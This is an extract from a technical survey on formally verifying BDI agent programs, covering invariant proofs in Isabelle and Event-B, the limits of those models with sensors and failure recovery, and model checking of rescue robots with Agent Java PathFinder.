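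A SimpleBDI agent never executes a plan whose guard is false, whatever its plans are. This follows from the invariant "if the stage is 'execute', the guard of the current plan is true". The invariant holds at the start, where the stage is "perceive". Perceive and Execute both end in a stage other than "execute", so they cannot make it false. Select ends in "execute", but its precondition requires the guard to be true and it doesn't change any beliefs, so the guard is still true afterwards.

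Does this rule out the bug in the toy search robot, which could decide to leave after its sensors had withdrawn the report of a survivor? Unfortunately it does not. The Call for help plan has two steps, and Dennis and Oren's recipe turns a sequence like this into two plans linked by a placeholder belief:

| Plan | Guard | Belief updates | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help, part 1 | `found` | add `sent` | send the position |
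| Call for help, part 2 | `sent` | remove `sent`, add `can_leave` | none |

Perceive runs between the two parts and can remove `found`. The guard of part 2 is still true when this happens, so the agent adds `can_leave` without grounds. The invariant above holds throughout, so the verifier needs a more specific one to find the bug, such as "if the agent believes `sent`, it believes `found` or `area_empty`". The proof of this invariant fails at the Perceive update that removes `found`. Repeating `found` in the guard of part 2 stops the agent from adding `can_leave` here, but the agent then also needs a plan that removes the leftover `sent`.

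Formalising the cycle also helps catch mistakes in its definition. Dennis and Oren intend the agent to choose only among the most preferred applicable plans, but their published function goes through the plans in order and compares each one only with those after it. Suppose a robot in danger has two applicable plans, Halt with priority 2 and Move with priority 1, and Halt comes first. The function keeps Halt because Move is not preferred to it. It also keeps Move, because no plans remain to compare it with, and the agent chooses between the two at random. An attempt to prove that the agent always selects a most preferred plan would therefore fail on this definition.

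Verifiers can find problems like this by running the model before they try to prove anything. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* gives Z-Machines a semantics that Isabelle can turn into a running program. An `animate` command lists the enabled operations, the user picks one, and the program moves to the next state. The user has to limit each parameter to finitely many values, but a few minutes of stepping through the reasoning cycle would be enough to see the robot choose Move.

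### The Conceptual Agent Notation

Xu and colleagues point out that the two agent languages modelled in Isabelle are both very simple, with plans that contain only actions. They work instead with the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which Xu and three other researchers had already encoded for model checking using graph-like structures called bigraphs. A plan body $P$ in CAN has the following grammar:

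$$P ::= \mathit{act} \mid\ ?\varphi \mid +b \mid -b \mid e \mid P_1;P_2 \mid P_1 \parallel P_2 \mid \mathrm{goal}(\varphi_s, e, \varphi_f)$$

The first four forms perform an action, test a belief formula, add a belief and remove a belief, respectively. The form $e$ is a subgoal. When the agent reaches $e$, it selects a plan for $e$ and replaces $e$ with that plan's body, so plans can nest. The agent executes $P_1;P_2$ in order and can interleave the steps of $P_1 \parallel P_2$.

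The last form is a declarative goal. The agent works on $e$ to make $\varphi_s$ true, gives up if the failure condition $\varphi_f$ becomes true, and tries again if neither is true when $e$ finishes. An ordinary subgoal, by contrast, counts as done once its plan finishes, even if the plan achieved nothing.

Xu and colleagues encode this grammar in Event-B, a formalism for modelling systems as state machines. Its tool, Rodin, generates the formulas that need proof and helps the user prove them. An Event-B model keeps constants and their axioms in contexts, and variables, invariants and operations in machines. (Event-B calls the operations "events", but in CAN an event is something that triggers a plan.) Theories add new data types and operators that any model can import.

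With shortened names, the data type for plan bodies is

```
Program ::= action(a, t)  |  event(e, t)
         |  sequence(Program, Program)
         |  concurrent(Program, Program)
         |  goal(Formula, (e, t), Formula)
```

where `a` and `e` are names of actions and events and `t` stands for their arguments. The definition is recursive, so a program can contain other programs to any depth. Belief formulas have a similar data type, with constructors for atoms, "and", "or", "not", true and false. Tests and belief updates need no constructors of their own because actions can replace them. For example, $?\varphi$ becomes an action with precondition $\varphi$ and no effects.

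The encoding also handles variables. A plan for moving from waypoint $X$ to waypoint $Y$ stands for the set of all its instances, and Event-B can define this set with a single expression, however many waypoints there are. In the propositional GOAL framework, each location needed its own symbol and frame axioms.

### What "faithful" means

Xu and colleagues call their encoding faithful, by which they mean two things. Coverage means that every well-formed piece of CAN syntax has a representation in Event-B. Uniqueness means that different pieces of syntax have different representations. If $\mathit{enc}$ is the encoding, then

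$$\mathit{enc}(P) = \mathit{enc}(Q) \Rightarrow P = Q$$

They argue that the data types cover the grammar because they copy it case by case. For uniqueness, they rely on the fact that two values of an inductive data type are equal only if the same constructor built them from equal parts. A sequence can therefore never equal a concurrent program, and no information about the program's text is lost.

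This property is useful, but "faithful" is too strong a word for it. Numbering all CAN programs in alphabetical order would also provide coverage and uniqueness, but the numbers would contain no information about what the programs do.

A faithful encoding also preserves any mistakes in the program. In Xu and colleagues' example, a rover has to reach a goal location. They first describe its mission as failing if the battery is empty and the rover is not at the goal, but in the version they encode, the mission fails as soon as power is low away from the goal, which is when the rover should be driving to a charging station. Both conditions are well-formed, so nothing in the encoding shows which one they meant. The mistake doesn't affect the proof below, which doesn't use the failure condition.

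### The rover's battery

The rover travels from `init_loc` to `goal_loc` through a chain of waypoints. It believes that its power is high, low or empty, and it starts with high power. Its actions affect power as follows.

| Action | Effect on power |
|---|---|
| `move_high` | high becomes low |
| `move_low` | low becomes empty |
| `charge_locate` (drive to or from a charging station) | none |
| `charge` | becomes high |
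| `stop` | none |

Two plans handle navigation before the rover reaches the goal. One, whose condition includes $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty})$, moves the rover to the next waypoint and continues. The other applies when power is low and takes the rover to the nearest station, charges it and brings it back. At low power both plans can apply, and the agent may pick either.

The safety property is that the rover never believes its battery is empty:

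$$\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty}) \notin \mathcal{B}$$

The proof fails at `move_low`. Suppose the rover has made its first move and believes it is at the first waypoint $X$ with low power. Since the battery is not empty, the movement plan applies. If the agent selects it, the rover moves to the next waypoint $Y$ and its belief base becomes

$$\mathcal{B}' = (\mathcal{B} \setminus \{\mathit{at}(X), \mathit{power}(\mathit{low})\}) \cup \{\mathit{at}(Y), \mathit{power}(\mathit{empty})\}$$

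The invariant holds for $\mathcal{B}$ but not for $\mathcal{B}'$. The rover can reach $\mathcal{B}$ in one move, so the bug exposed by the failed proof is real.

Xu and colleagues repair the plan by changing its condition to $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{low})$. The induction now works. At the start power is high, so the invariant holds. For the inductive step, assume that $\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty}) \notin \mathcal{B}$ and go through the actions:

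- `charge_locate` and `stop` do not change the power beliefs.
- `charge` adds $\mathit{power}(\mathit{high})$.
- `move_high` adds $\mathit{power}(\mathit{low})$.
- `move_low` is the only action that adds $\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty})$, but it needs low power, and the repaired plan does not let the rover move then.

So $\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty}) \notin \mathcal{B}'$ in every case. Rodin accepted the proof for the repaired model, which Xu and colleagues have published.

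They describe the new condition as stronger than the old one, but this is true only given the invariant, which guarantees that the battery is never empty. Without the invariant, an empty battery would satisfy $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{low})$ but not $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty})$.

The repair makes the rover cautious. It has to recharge before every move except the first, even if the goal is the next waypoint, and if it ever found no charging station it would stay where it was, with the invariant still true. The invariant also forbids the rover to arrive at the goal with an empty battery, which the original mission counts as a success. A better one would be

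$$\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty}) \in \mathcal{B} \Rightarrow \mathit{at}(\mathit{goal\_loc}) \in \mathcal{B}$$

The movement plan could then allow a move at low power if $Y$ is the goal. Xu and colleagues mention invariants that combine power and location but leave them to future work.

### Control flags in place of a reasoning cycle

The battery proof is about a machine simpler than a CAN agent with subgoals and declarative goals. Xu and colleagues build this machine in three stages. The first version can perform any action whose precondition is true. The second gives each action its own operation, which makes the proofs easier. Neither version uses the plan library, so both allow `move_low` whenever power is low, and the invariant would fail in both even after the repair.

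The final version adds control flags that restrict the order of the actions. For example, the rover can charge only if the flag `needToCharge` is on. Charging turns this flag off and turns on `needToGobackFromCharge`. Xu and colleagues chose these flags by hand to reflect the plans. The machine doesn't execute plan bodies, so the proof doesn't involve the constructors for subgoals, concurrency and declarative goals. If a programmer changes a plan's condition in the library, the machine stays the same until someone also changes the flags.

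Each version refines the one before, meaning that every step it can take is also possible in the earlier version. This guarantees that the flags do not change how actions affect the beliefs, but not that the flags match the plan library, because a refinement can remove steps. If the flags had accidentally ruled out moves at low power while the original plan still allowed them, Rodin would have accepted the proof and the agent could still have run its battery down.

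Xu and colleagues' 2026 work encodes CAN's syntax and the effects of its actions, but not yet its operational semantics, which they name as the next step. Encoding the semantics would mean adding operations for selecting plans, expanding subgoals, interleaving concurrent programs and retrying goals, so that the order of actions would follow from the plan library.

The battery proof would then become harder. A CAN agent checks the movement plan's condition when it selects the plan, but the move comes later, through the subgoal `movement(X,Y)`. If a concurrent program used some power in between, the rover could start with high power, pass the check and still execute `move_low`. To rule this out, the invariant would need another clause about moves already waiting among the agent's intentions, just as the toy robot's invariant needed one about waiting updates to `can_leave`.

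## What a formal model of an agent's reasoning leaves out

Xu and colleagues could prove that their rover never believes its battery is empty because only the rover's five actions change its beliefs. A real rover would also have a battery sensor. Suppose the verifier tries to prove a two-line invariant about its belief base $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty}) \notin \mathcal{B}\\
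&\mathcal{B} \text{ contains exactly one power level}
\end{aligned}$$

With the repaired movement plan, all five actions preserve both lines. Suppose a cold night then drains the battery and the sensor reports it. If the perception software replaces the old reading with `power(empty)`, the first line becomes false. If it adds the new reading without deleting the old one, both lines become false.

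For a rover with a sensor, the repair makes the plan worse. The repaired plan's condition is $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{low})$, which an empty battery satisfies, so the agent selects the movement plan although both of its driving actions need power. The original condition, $\neg\mathit{power}(\mathit{empty})$, would have prevented this. The proof that led to the repair was correct for a rover without a sensor.

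### Events that the agent does not control

A verifier can look up what an action does to the agent's beliefs, but has to make an assumption about what the sensors may report. If a percept $V$ removes the beliefs $V^-$ and adds the beliefs $V^+$, the proof of an invariant $I$ requires

$$I(\mathcal{B}) \land A(\mathcal{B}, V) \Rightarrow I\big((\mathcal{B} \setminus V^-) \cup V^+\big)$$

where $A$ is the assumption about which percepts can arrive. If $A$ allows every percept, the proof about the battery fails. If $A$ excludes reports of an empty battery, the proof succeeds, but then the theorem mostly repeats what the verifier assumed about the hardware. Jensen and colleagues expect this difficulty with any model of an agent in its surroundings: proofs about a very general model will probably fail, and proofs about a very narrow one may establish too little.

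Changing the property instead often helps. If the movement plan has the condition $\mathit{power}(\mathit{high})$, the agent believes that power is high whenever it selects the plan, whatever the sensor reports. Proving this requires no assumption about percepts, and the property concerns something the programmer controls.

Assumptions about the environment are also easy to make without noticing. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives the example of a robot that clears rubbish from a grid. Let $m(\ell)$ be the amount of rubbish at location $\ell$, $v(\ell)$ the amount the robot believes is there (or "unknown"), and $h$ the amount it is carrying. The robot senses any unknown location it is at. If it is carrying nothing and believes there is rubbish at its location, it picks some up, carries it to a bin and drops it. Otherwise it goes to a location that it believes has rubbish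 or that it knows nothing about. It stops when $h = 0$ and $v(\ell) = 0$ everywhere.

Winikoff proves that the robot always gets there, using a number that measures the remaining work:

$$M = \frac{h}{2} + \sum_{\ell} w(\ell)$$

Here $w(\ell)$ is $v(\ell)$ if the robot has a value for that location and $N+1$ if it does not, where $N$ is the largest amount of rubbish at any location. Sensing replaces $N+1$ with at most $N$. Picking up $t$ units lowers $v$ by $t$ and raises $h$ by $t$, so $M$ falls by $t/2$. Dropping the rubbish sets $h$ to 0. Moving does not change $M$, but the robot never moves twice in a row. So $M$ keeps falling until it reaches 0, and then the robot has achieved its goal.

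When Winikoff ran the program, it failed in several ways.

| Starting situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| $v(\ell) = 0$ but $m(\ell) > 0$ | finished and left the rubbish there |
| $v(\ell) > 0$ but $m(\ell) = 0$ | tried forever to pick up nothing |
| $0 < v(\ell) < m(\ell)$ | could pick up more than it believed was there, making $v(\ell)$ negative |
| no bins | picked up rubbish and had nowhere to take it |

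The informal paper proof assumed that there was a bin and that $v(\ell) = m(\ell)$ wherever the robot had a value. A proof assistant would have exposed both assumptions. For example, $M$ falls during a pick-up only if $t > 0$, which requires $m(\ell) > 0$, but the plan's condition guarantees only $v(\ell) > 0$. The verifier would have to add $v(\ell) = m(\ell)$ as an invariant. All four of the robot's actions preserve it, but it fails if a passer-by drops a can on a clean square.

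A proof assistant would not reveal other assumptions either. Winikoff lists several, including that nothing ever blocks a path, that the robot never breaks down and that it navigates perfectly. A prover cannot detect the first assumption if the model has no way to represent a blocked path.

Formal models usually leave out the people around a system as well. Winikoff cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992, which attributed over 90% to faulty interaction between people and computers and at most 3% to software bugs. The data are old and do not concern agents, so the percentages may not apply to agents today, but a proof about the program alone would have addressed only the bugs.

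### Nested plans and failure recovery

The Isabelle/HOL and Event-B proofs include no case in which a plan fails partway and the agent tries another, though working BDI agents routinely switch plans this way. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that wants to go home and can catch a train, cycle or take a bus. If the trains turn out to be late, it tries one of the other plans.

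They count the possible runs of such an agent using a goal-plan tree, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes as a standard abstraction of many BDI platforms. Goals and plans alternate in the tree. A goal needs one of its plans to succeed, and a plan needs all of its subgoals to succeed. Let every goal have $j$ plans, let every plan above the bottom layer have $k$ subgoals, and let the depth $d$ be the number of layers of goals. If no action ever fails, the number of ways to achieve a goal $g_d$ follows from

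$$n(g_d) = j\,n(p_{d-1}), \qquad n(p_d) = n(g_d)^k, \qquad n(p_0) = 1$$

which for $k > 1$ gives

$$n(g_d) = j^{(k^d-1)/(k-1)}$$

If each goal has two plans and each plan above depth one has two subgoals, the number of ways to succeed grows quickly with depth. At depth one, the plans contain only actions, so there are 2 ways. At depth two, the agent chooses between two plans, each with two subgoals that it can achieve in 2 ways, so there are $2 \times 2^2 = 8$. There are $2 \times 8^2 = 128$ ways at depth three and $2 \times 128^2 = 32{,}768$ at depth four. Each total is 2 raised to the number of choices the agent makes in a single run, which is 15 at depth four.

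Now let actions fail. After a failure the agent tries a plan it has not yet tried for that goal, and the goal fails only if every plan has failed. If each plan can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways, the goal can succeed and fail in

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{j!}{(j-i)!}\, f^{\,i-1} s \qquad\text{and}\qquad j!\,f^{\,j}$$

ways respectively. With two plans this comes to $2s + 2fs$ successes and $2f^2$ failures. If each plan is a single action, then $s = f = 1$, so there are 4 ways to succeed and 2 ways to fail.

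At depth two, suppose that each plan has an action before, between and after its two subgoals. Both subgoals must succeed, and each can do so in 4 ways, so a plan can succeed in $s = 4^2 = 16$ ways. It can fail at any of five points: the first action (1 way), the first subgoal (2), the middle action (4, one for each way the first subgoal can succeed), the second subgoal ($4 \times 2 = 8$) or the last action (16). A plan can therefore fail in $f = 31$ ways, and the goal can succeed in $2 \times 16 + 2 \times 31 \times 16 = 1{,}024$ ways.

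| Depth | Ways to succeed if no action fails | Ways to succeed with failures and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | about $6.33 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 32,768 | about $1.2 \times 10^{52}$ |

Real agents do not have such regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow agent with 57 goals from the car maker Daimler. The agent has 294,912 ways to succeed without failures, and with recovery it has between about $10^{12}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

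Leaving recovery out of the agent would make it easier to analyse but much less useful. With three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan, three layers of goals and a 5% chance that any action fails, the main goal fails 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it. The calculation assumes that actions fail independently, so 0.81% is too low for a robot whose plans can all fail together, for example because of a dead battery.

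### Induction over plans

Winikoff and Cranefield asked whether anyone could test every path, and these counts show that nobody can. A proof does not have to go through the paths one by one. Winikoff points out that proofs about subgoals combine in a way that tests do not. If the agent always achieves subgoal $G_1$, and the result of $G_1$ guarantees whatever the proof about $G_2$ assumes, then the agent always achieves $G_1$ followed by $G_2$. Separate tests of the two subgoals do not support this conclusion, since $G_1$ may leave the agent in a situation where nobody tested $G_2$.

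The verifier can therefore work up the tree by induction, proving one lemma for each plan and each goal using only the lemmas about the layer below. The depth-three tree has 21 goals and 42 plans, so 63 lemmas cover its trillions of paths. Adding another layer multiplies the number of lemmas by about four but raises the number of paths to roughly its fourth power.

Failure complicates the lemmas because a failed plan has often already changed something. Suppose the agent in the example leaves its bicycle at the office, walks to the station and finds that the trains are late. The cycling plan requires that it is not raining and that the agent has a bicycle. Both conditions hold, so the agent may select the plan even though the bicycle is a mile away. In a model that leaves out recovery from failure, one could correctly prove that the agent cycles only from the office, but the theorem would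 be false of the real agent.

A lemma about a plan has to state what holds if the plan fails as well as what holds if it succeeds. If the verifier can find one condition that holds after any failed plan and from which every other plan can start, the order of the attempts no longer matters, and the proof doesn't have to consider all $j!$ orders in which $j$ plans could be tried.

Plans that set their own goal again, like the rover's navigation plan, make the tree infinite. Induction then needs a quantity that decreases with each repetition, like Winikoff's $M$. For the rover, the proof could use the number of waypoints left, but a detour to the charging station doesn't change that number, so the verifier must prove separately that detours cannot go on forever.

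Interleaving causes more trouble. The induction treats each plan as if it ran alone, but an agent with several intentions may execute a step of one plan between any two steps of another. Two plans of $l$ steps each can interleave in

$$\binom{2l}{l} = \frac{(2l)!}{l!\,l!}$$

orders, which is 252 for five steps and 184,756 for ten. The verifier can still avoid enumerating them by checking that every step of one plan preserves every condition the other plan relies on between its steps. For two ten-step plans this takes about 200 checks.

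Some of these checks may fail. When the vacuum cleaner interleaved its two cleaning plans, `moveR` in one plan removed the belief `room1`, which `suck` in the other plan depended on. If such a step is harmless at some stages of the other plan and harmful at others, the verifier has to include each plan's progress in the conditions. Two ten-step plans have 121 combinations of positions, but five have 161,051. Interleaving therefore brings back much the same growth that limits model checkers.

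### What success to ask for

For an agent in an unreliable environment, "the agent eventually achieves $\varphi$" is usually false, and so nobody can prove it. A path may be blocked, or a location may be further away than the robot's fuel allows. Winikoff proposes to require success only where success is possible, which he writes in dynamic logic as

$$\big(I \land \exists A \in \mathcal{A}^*.\,[A]G\big) \Rightarrow [\mathcal{P}]G$$

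$I$ stands for the assumptions about the initial state, $\mathcal{A}^*$ for all sequences of the agent's actions, $\mathcal{P}$ for its program and $G$ for its goal. If some sequence of actions achieves the goal, the program must achieve it too.

Winikoff himself points out that this requirement is still too strong. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and an agent may open only one. Some action wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win it, even though the agent has no way to know which door to open. He suggests that a better definition of "possible" would represent the information available to the agent, but he does not give one.

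One could replace the sequence of actions with a strategy, a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far. The same strategy would have to work in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. No single strategy wins the prize whether it is behind the left door or the right one, so the model would not require the agent to win. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) instead restricts strategies to those that follow from the agent's plan library. The agent picks an active goal and a plan for it, and the goal stays active if the plan fails. This restriction is useful to someone verifying what a particular program can achieve, but a badly written plan library makes it easy to meet a standard based on what is "possible".

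Box formulas ignore runs that never finish, so the robot that tries forever to pick up nothing also satisfies Winikoff's formula. Similarly, a sequence $A$ that the agent cannot execute makes success look possible when it is not. The verifier has to add the conditions that $A$ can run to the end and that $\mathcal{P}$ terminates.

More modest claims are provable with the methods described so far:

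- If every action works whenever its precondition holds, and nothing else changes the environment, the agent achieves its goal. Winikoff's proof has this form once he has stated its assumptions.
- If at most $n$ actions fail, and a failed action changes nothing, the agent still achieves its goal. Each failure then costs the cleaning robot one attempt but does not increase $M$.
- The agent eventually either achieves its goal or runs out of plans to try. If the goal-plan tree is finite and every action ends in success or failure, this holds however many actions fail.

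The last claim is the most useful for a robot that can call a person for help, because it guarantees that the robot will eventually stop trying.

A proof that a cleaning robot will eventually finish may also be too weak, because the robot could still take a year. Winikoff defines a reasonably good program as one whose cost is at most some fixed multiple of the best possible cost. He also ran his robot from 57,344 starting configurations on a two-by-two grid. It travelled 6.18 squares on average and 26 in the worst case, which occurred only four times, so random tests would probably have missed it.

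With little extra work, a proof here can limit how many actions the robot takes, rather than show only that it eventually finishes. If the robot starts empty-handed and knows nothing about the grid's four squares, and each square holds at most three units of rubbish, then $M$ starts at 16. Every action except a move lowers $M$ by at least 0.5, so there are at most 32 such actions. The robot never moves twice in a row, so it finishes within 64 actions.

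### The model and the running interpreter

The interpreter that runs an agent program may not follow the model. Winikoff and Cranefield note that platforms differ in how agents select among applicable plans, so their analysis allows any order. A safety proof that relies on a particular order holds only where the interpreter follows that order, but a proof can cover all of these platforms by allowing any order.

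Interpreters also differ in how they recover from a failed plan. Many try another plan, but Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), generates a failure event for which the programmer can write a plan. In 3APL and 2APL, the programmer can write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. An interpreter could also post the goal again without recording which plans it had tried. It might then select the same failing plan forever, and the claim that the agent eventually succeeds or runs out of plans would be false.

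The Daimler team ran into this kind of problem when it built a demonstrator on one agent engine and the later prototype with another tool. According to the team's report, which Winikoff and Cranefield reproduce in part, the engine and the tool treated plan conditions and maintenance goals differently. This caused deviant behaviour and made testing harder.

Belief queries can also behave differently in a running agent than in a propositional model, where a formula either follows from the belief base or does not. Jason and GOAL allow Prolog-like rules, so a query may have infinitely many answers, which would give the agent infinitely many instances of a plan to choose from. Winikoff and Cranefield exclude this case. A query may also return no answer because the search never ends. Suppose the belief base has the rule that *a* is connected to *b* if *a* is connected to some *c* and a road leads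 from *c* to *b*. If this rule comes first, ordinary Prolog tries to prove that *a* is connected to something by first trying to prove the same thing, and never stops. The agent then hangs, even though the model counts the connection as a belief.

Translating between the model and the program by hand introduces further differences. In Winikoff's model, "unknown" is a separate value, but his implementation represents it as −1. If the robot believes that a square has one unit of rubbish and picks up two, its record for that square becomes −1. The program treats this as "unknown", senses the square again and recovers by accident. If the robot picks up three units, the record becomes −2, which no plan handles.

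Winikoff looks for such differences by running the implementation and an executable version of the model on every small case. The implementation took just under 44 minutes to run through 35,840,000 starting configurations of a two-by-two grid. Both versions showed the same kinds of error, except that the model rejected negative amounts of rubbish immediately. Winikoff and Cranefield similarly checked their own model against JACK, a commercial BDI platform. For two small trees, JACK produced exactly the runs that the model predicted, 6 for one tree and 162 for the other. These checks take little effort and would catch many translation errors, but they cover only the cases someone runs.

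A verified interpreter would replace the comparison with a theorem. Its developers would write the function $\mathit{step}$, which computes the agent's next state, inside the proof assistant and prove that it always follows the operational semantics:

$$\mathit{step}(s) = s' \ \Rightarrow\ s \longrightarrow s'$$

Every run of the interpreter is then a run that the semantics allows, so any safety property of the semantics also holds for the interpreter. An interpreter that stops immediately satisfies the formula, so to establish progress the developers would also have to prove that their interpreter takes a step whenever one is possible and that it meets any fairness assumption in the progress proof. Isabelle already generates a program from the verified Z-Machine definition, but this helps only if the robot runs that program.

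A proved translation would help where the interpreter and the proof use different descriptions of the agent, as with GOAL code and Jensen's Hoare triples. The theorem would state that every program the translator accepts satisfies, when run, all the triples the translator produces for it. No one would have to copy the program's rules by hand, and only the triples about percepts would still require manual work. Whenever a programmer changed a plan, the translator would produce a new specification to verify.

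## Checking an agent's decisions with a model checker

One way to close the gap between an agent's formal model and its running program is to prove the interpreter correct. Another is to run the interpreter inside a program model checker, a verification tool that follows every branch the execution can take. Program model checkers are the main alternative to proof for BDI agents.

In early work, Bordini and three colleagues (2006) translated a finite-state version of AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs*, point out that this work included no proof that the translation was correct. Bordini's group also translated AgentSpeak programs into Java and checked them with the program model checker Java PathFinder. Java looked like the more promising target, but each new agent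 language would still have needed its own hand-written encoding of beliefs, plans and intentions.

### Running the interpreter along every branch

To avoid writing these encodings, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for making interpreters (*Model checking agent programming languages*, 2011). The AIL supplies the belief base, plan library, intentions and many common rules of the reasoning cycle, so the designer of an interpreter mostly arranges existing parts. They used it to build interpreters for GOAL and for Gwendolen, a BDI language that grew out of the early design work on the AIL.

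The AIL stores an intention as a table, which the agent executes from the top. Suppose a robot on the ground floor has the goal of cleaning room 1, which is upstairs, and has just set itself the subgoal of going there. A plan for this subgoal drops the top row, where the subgoal had no plan yet, and puts two new rows in its place. In a simplified form, the intention is then:

| Event that led to the step | Condition | Step |
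|---|---|---|
| goal `goto(room1)` | on the ground floor, and room 1 is upstairs | set the goal `goto(stairs)` |
| goal `goto(room1)` | none | set the goal `goto(room1)` again |
| goal `clean` | none | set the goal `vacuum(room1)` |

Everything the agent is doing is therefore ordinary data that a tool can save, restore and compare. Java PathFinder is a modified Java virtual machine (the program that executes compiled Java code) that can return to an earlier point in a run. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts it to interpreters built with the AIL. A check proceeds roughly as follows:

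1. AJPF starts the interpreter with the agent's program and initial beliefs.
2. When the interpreter reaches a choice, such as a random selection of sensor reports, AJPF saves the state and follows one option.
3. At certain points in the reasoning cycle, the interpreter notifies AJPF of a new state, and AJPF evaluates the property there.
4. When a run ends or returns to a state that AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back to the last choice and follows another option.

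The designer of the interpreter decides where the points in step 3 fall, so a property cannot refer to anything that happens between them.

Properties combine "always", "eventually" and "until" with five kinds of basic statement about an agent $a$ and its environment:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| $B_a f$ | $f$ follows from the agent's beliefs, as its language defines this |
| $G_a f$ | $f$ is one of the agent's goals |
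| $I_a f$ | $f$ is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| $A_a f$ | the last action that changed the environment was $f$, by this agent |
| $P(f)$ | $f$ is true in the simulated environment |

Here $f$ must be a single fact without variables, so the language can't express beliefs about beliefs. This restriction lets AJPF evaluate each statement by inspecting the agent's data, without considering possible worlds.

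To check a property, AJPF searches for a run that violates it. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so a run that violates it never ends. If there are only finitely many states, AJPF can find a violation by looking for a loop that the run can repeat forever without the required event happening.

Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreters follow the semantics of GOAL or Gwendolen, which they considered a significant task in itself. This matters less here than it would for a proof about a model, because if the robot runs the same interpreter that AJPF checks, the check can expose the effects of a mistake in it. However, the AIL is designed for fast checking rather than fast execution, which gives a developer a reason to deploy a different interpreter.

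### The rescue robot

The requirement that the search robot must not believe it can leave unless it has found someone or the area is empty came from a check with AJPF. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, print most of the Gwendolen program behind it. The robot searches a grid of three by three squares, and its main goal is to be able to leave. These are its plans for that goal:

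| Condition on beliefs | Body |
|---|---|
| it is in no square yet | record that it is in some unchecked square; move there |
| it is in a square with no human, and others are unchecked | record the square as empty; move to an unchecked one |
| it is in the last unchecked square, with no human | record the square as empty |
| it is in a square with a human | add `found` |
| `area_empty` | add `can_leave` |

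Another plan, triggered by `found`, sends the position to a second robot that lifts rubble. The first robot derives the belief `area_empty` when it believes each square is empty, rather than storing it.

The verifier first reads the program to see which sensor reports could affect it. Here only one can, the report of a human in the robot's current square. Each time the robot asks for its percepts, the simulated environment randomly includes this report or leaves it out, and AJPF follows both branches. If the robot took the squares in a fixed order and asked once in each, there would be ten runs, nine in which it stops at a different square and one in which it finds nobody. In the actual check, the report may also change while the robot stays in the same square. The reports don't depend on where a person actually is, so the check covers any sequence of reports, including those from a broken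 camera.

AJPF confirmed the leaving requirement under these conditions, but this does not mean that the robot copes well with false reports. In the toy version, the perception software could withdraw `found` when a "person" turned out to be a warm radiator. In the Gwendolen program, the camera only reports `human`, and the robot adds `found` itself. None of the printed plans removes `found`, so after mistaking a radiator for a person the robot continues to believe it has found someone, which is why the requirement still holds.

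Dennis and colleagues check only properties about the agent's beliefs and choices, because the assumptions in a detailed model of the rubble would be hidden in code that few people read. With arbitrary percepts, the only assumptions are which reports are possible and when they may change.

The lifting robot shows how a property can concern a choice. In one version, it keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Nobody can verify that it will eventually believe the person is free, because the sensors may never make that report. AJPF did verify

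$$B_l\,\mathit{human}(x,y) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(I_l\,\mathit{free} \lor B_l\,\mathit{free})$$

where $l$ is the lifting robot. If it believes there is a human at some position, it eventually intends to free the human or believes that it has done so. An obstinate pile of rubble cannot make this false, but a missing plan could.

### Joining checked parts by proof

To get from beliefs to facts, Dennis and colleagues use a small amount of theorem proving. AJPF first established that if the searching robot never believes it sees a human, it will at some point believe it is in each of the nine squares:

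$$\Box\neg B_s\,\mathit{human} \Rightarrow \big(\Diamond B_s\,\mathit{at}(0,0) \land \dots \land \Diamond B_s\,\mathit{at}(2,2)\big)$$

They then add three assumptions about the world:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays in one square.

The conclusion is that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning they are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human.

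The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot never finds the human. Since its sensors are correct, it never believes it sees a human, so by the checked property it eventually believes it is in the human's square. By the second assumption, it is there. Its sensors then detect the human, so the robot has found the human, which contradicts the supposition. The Logics Workbench, an automatic prover for temporal logic, confirmed this for the three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the human could keep moving to squares that the robot has already searched.

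The second assumption is slightly too strong for this program. Each plan adds the belief that the robot is in the next square before executing the move, so the belief is briefly false. The proof above still works if we assume only that the robot eventually reaches any square it believes it is in.

Proof can also combine results about several agents. For the searching robot $s$ and a simpler lifting robot $l$, which considers the person free once it has moved the rubble, the argument has three links:

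$$\begin{aligned}
&\Box(B_s\,\mathit{found} \Rightarrow \Diamond B_s\,\mathit{sent})\\
&\Box(B_s\,\mathit{sent} \Rightarrow \Diamond B_l\,\mathit{received})\\
&\Box(B_l\,\mathit{received} \Rightarrow \Diamond B_l\,\mathit{free})
\end{aligned}$$

AJPF checked the first link on the searcher alone and the last on the lifter alone, and the middle link is an assumption about the radio. Together, the three links imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Jensen's "leads to" steps for the block-fetching agent combine in the same way. Checking the robots separately also leaves far fewer states to check. If each robot had 1,000 states, the pair could have up to a million, but two separate checks would cover only 2,000.

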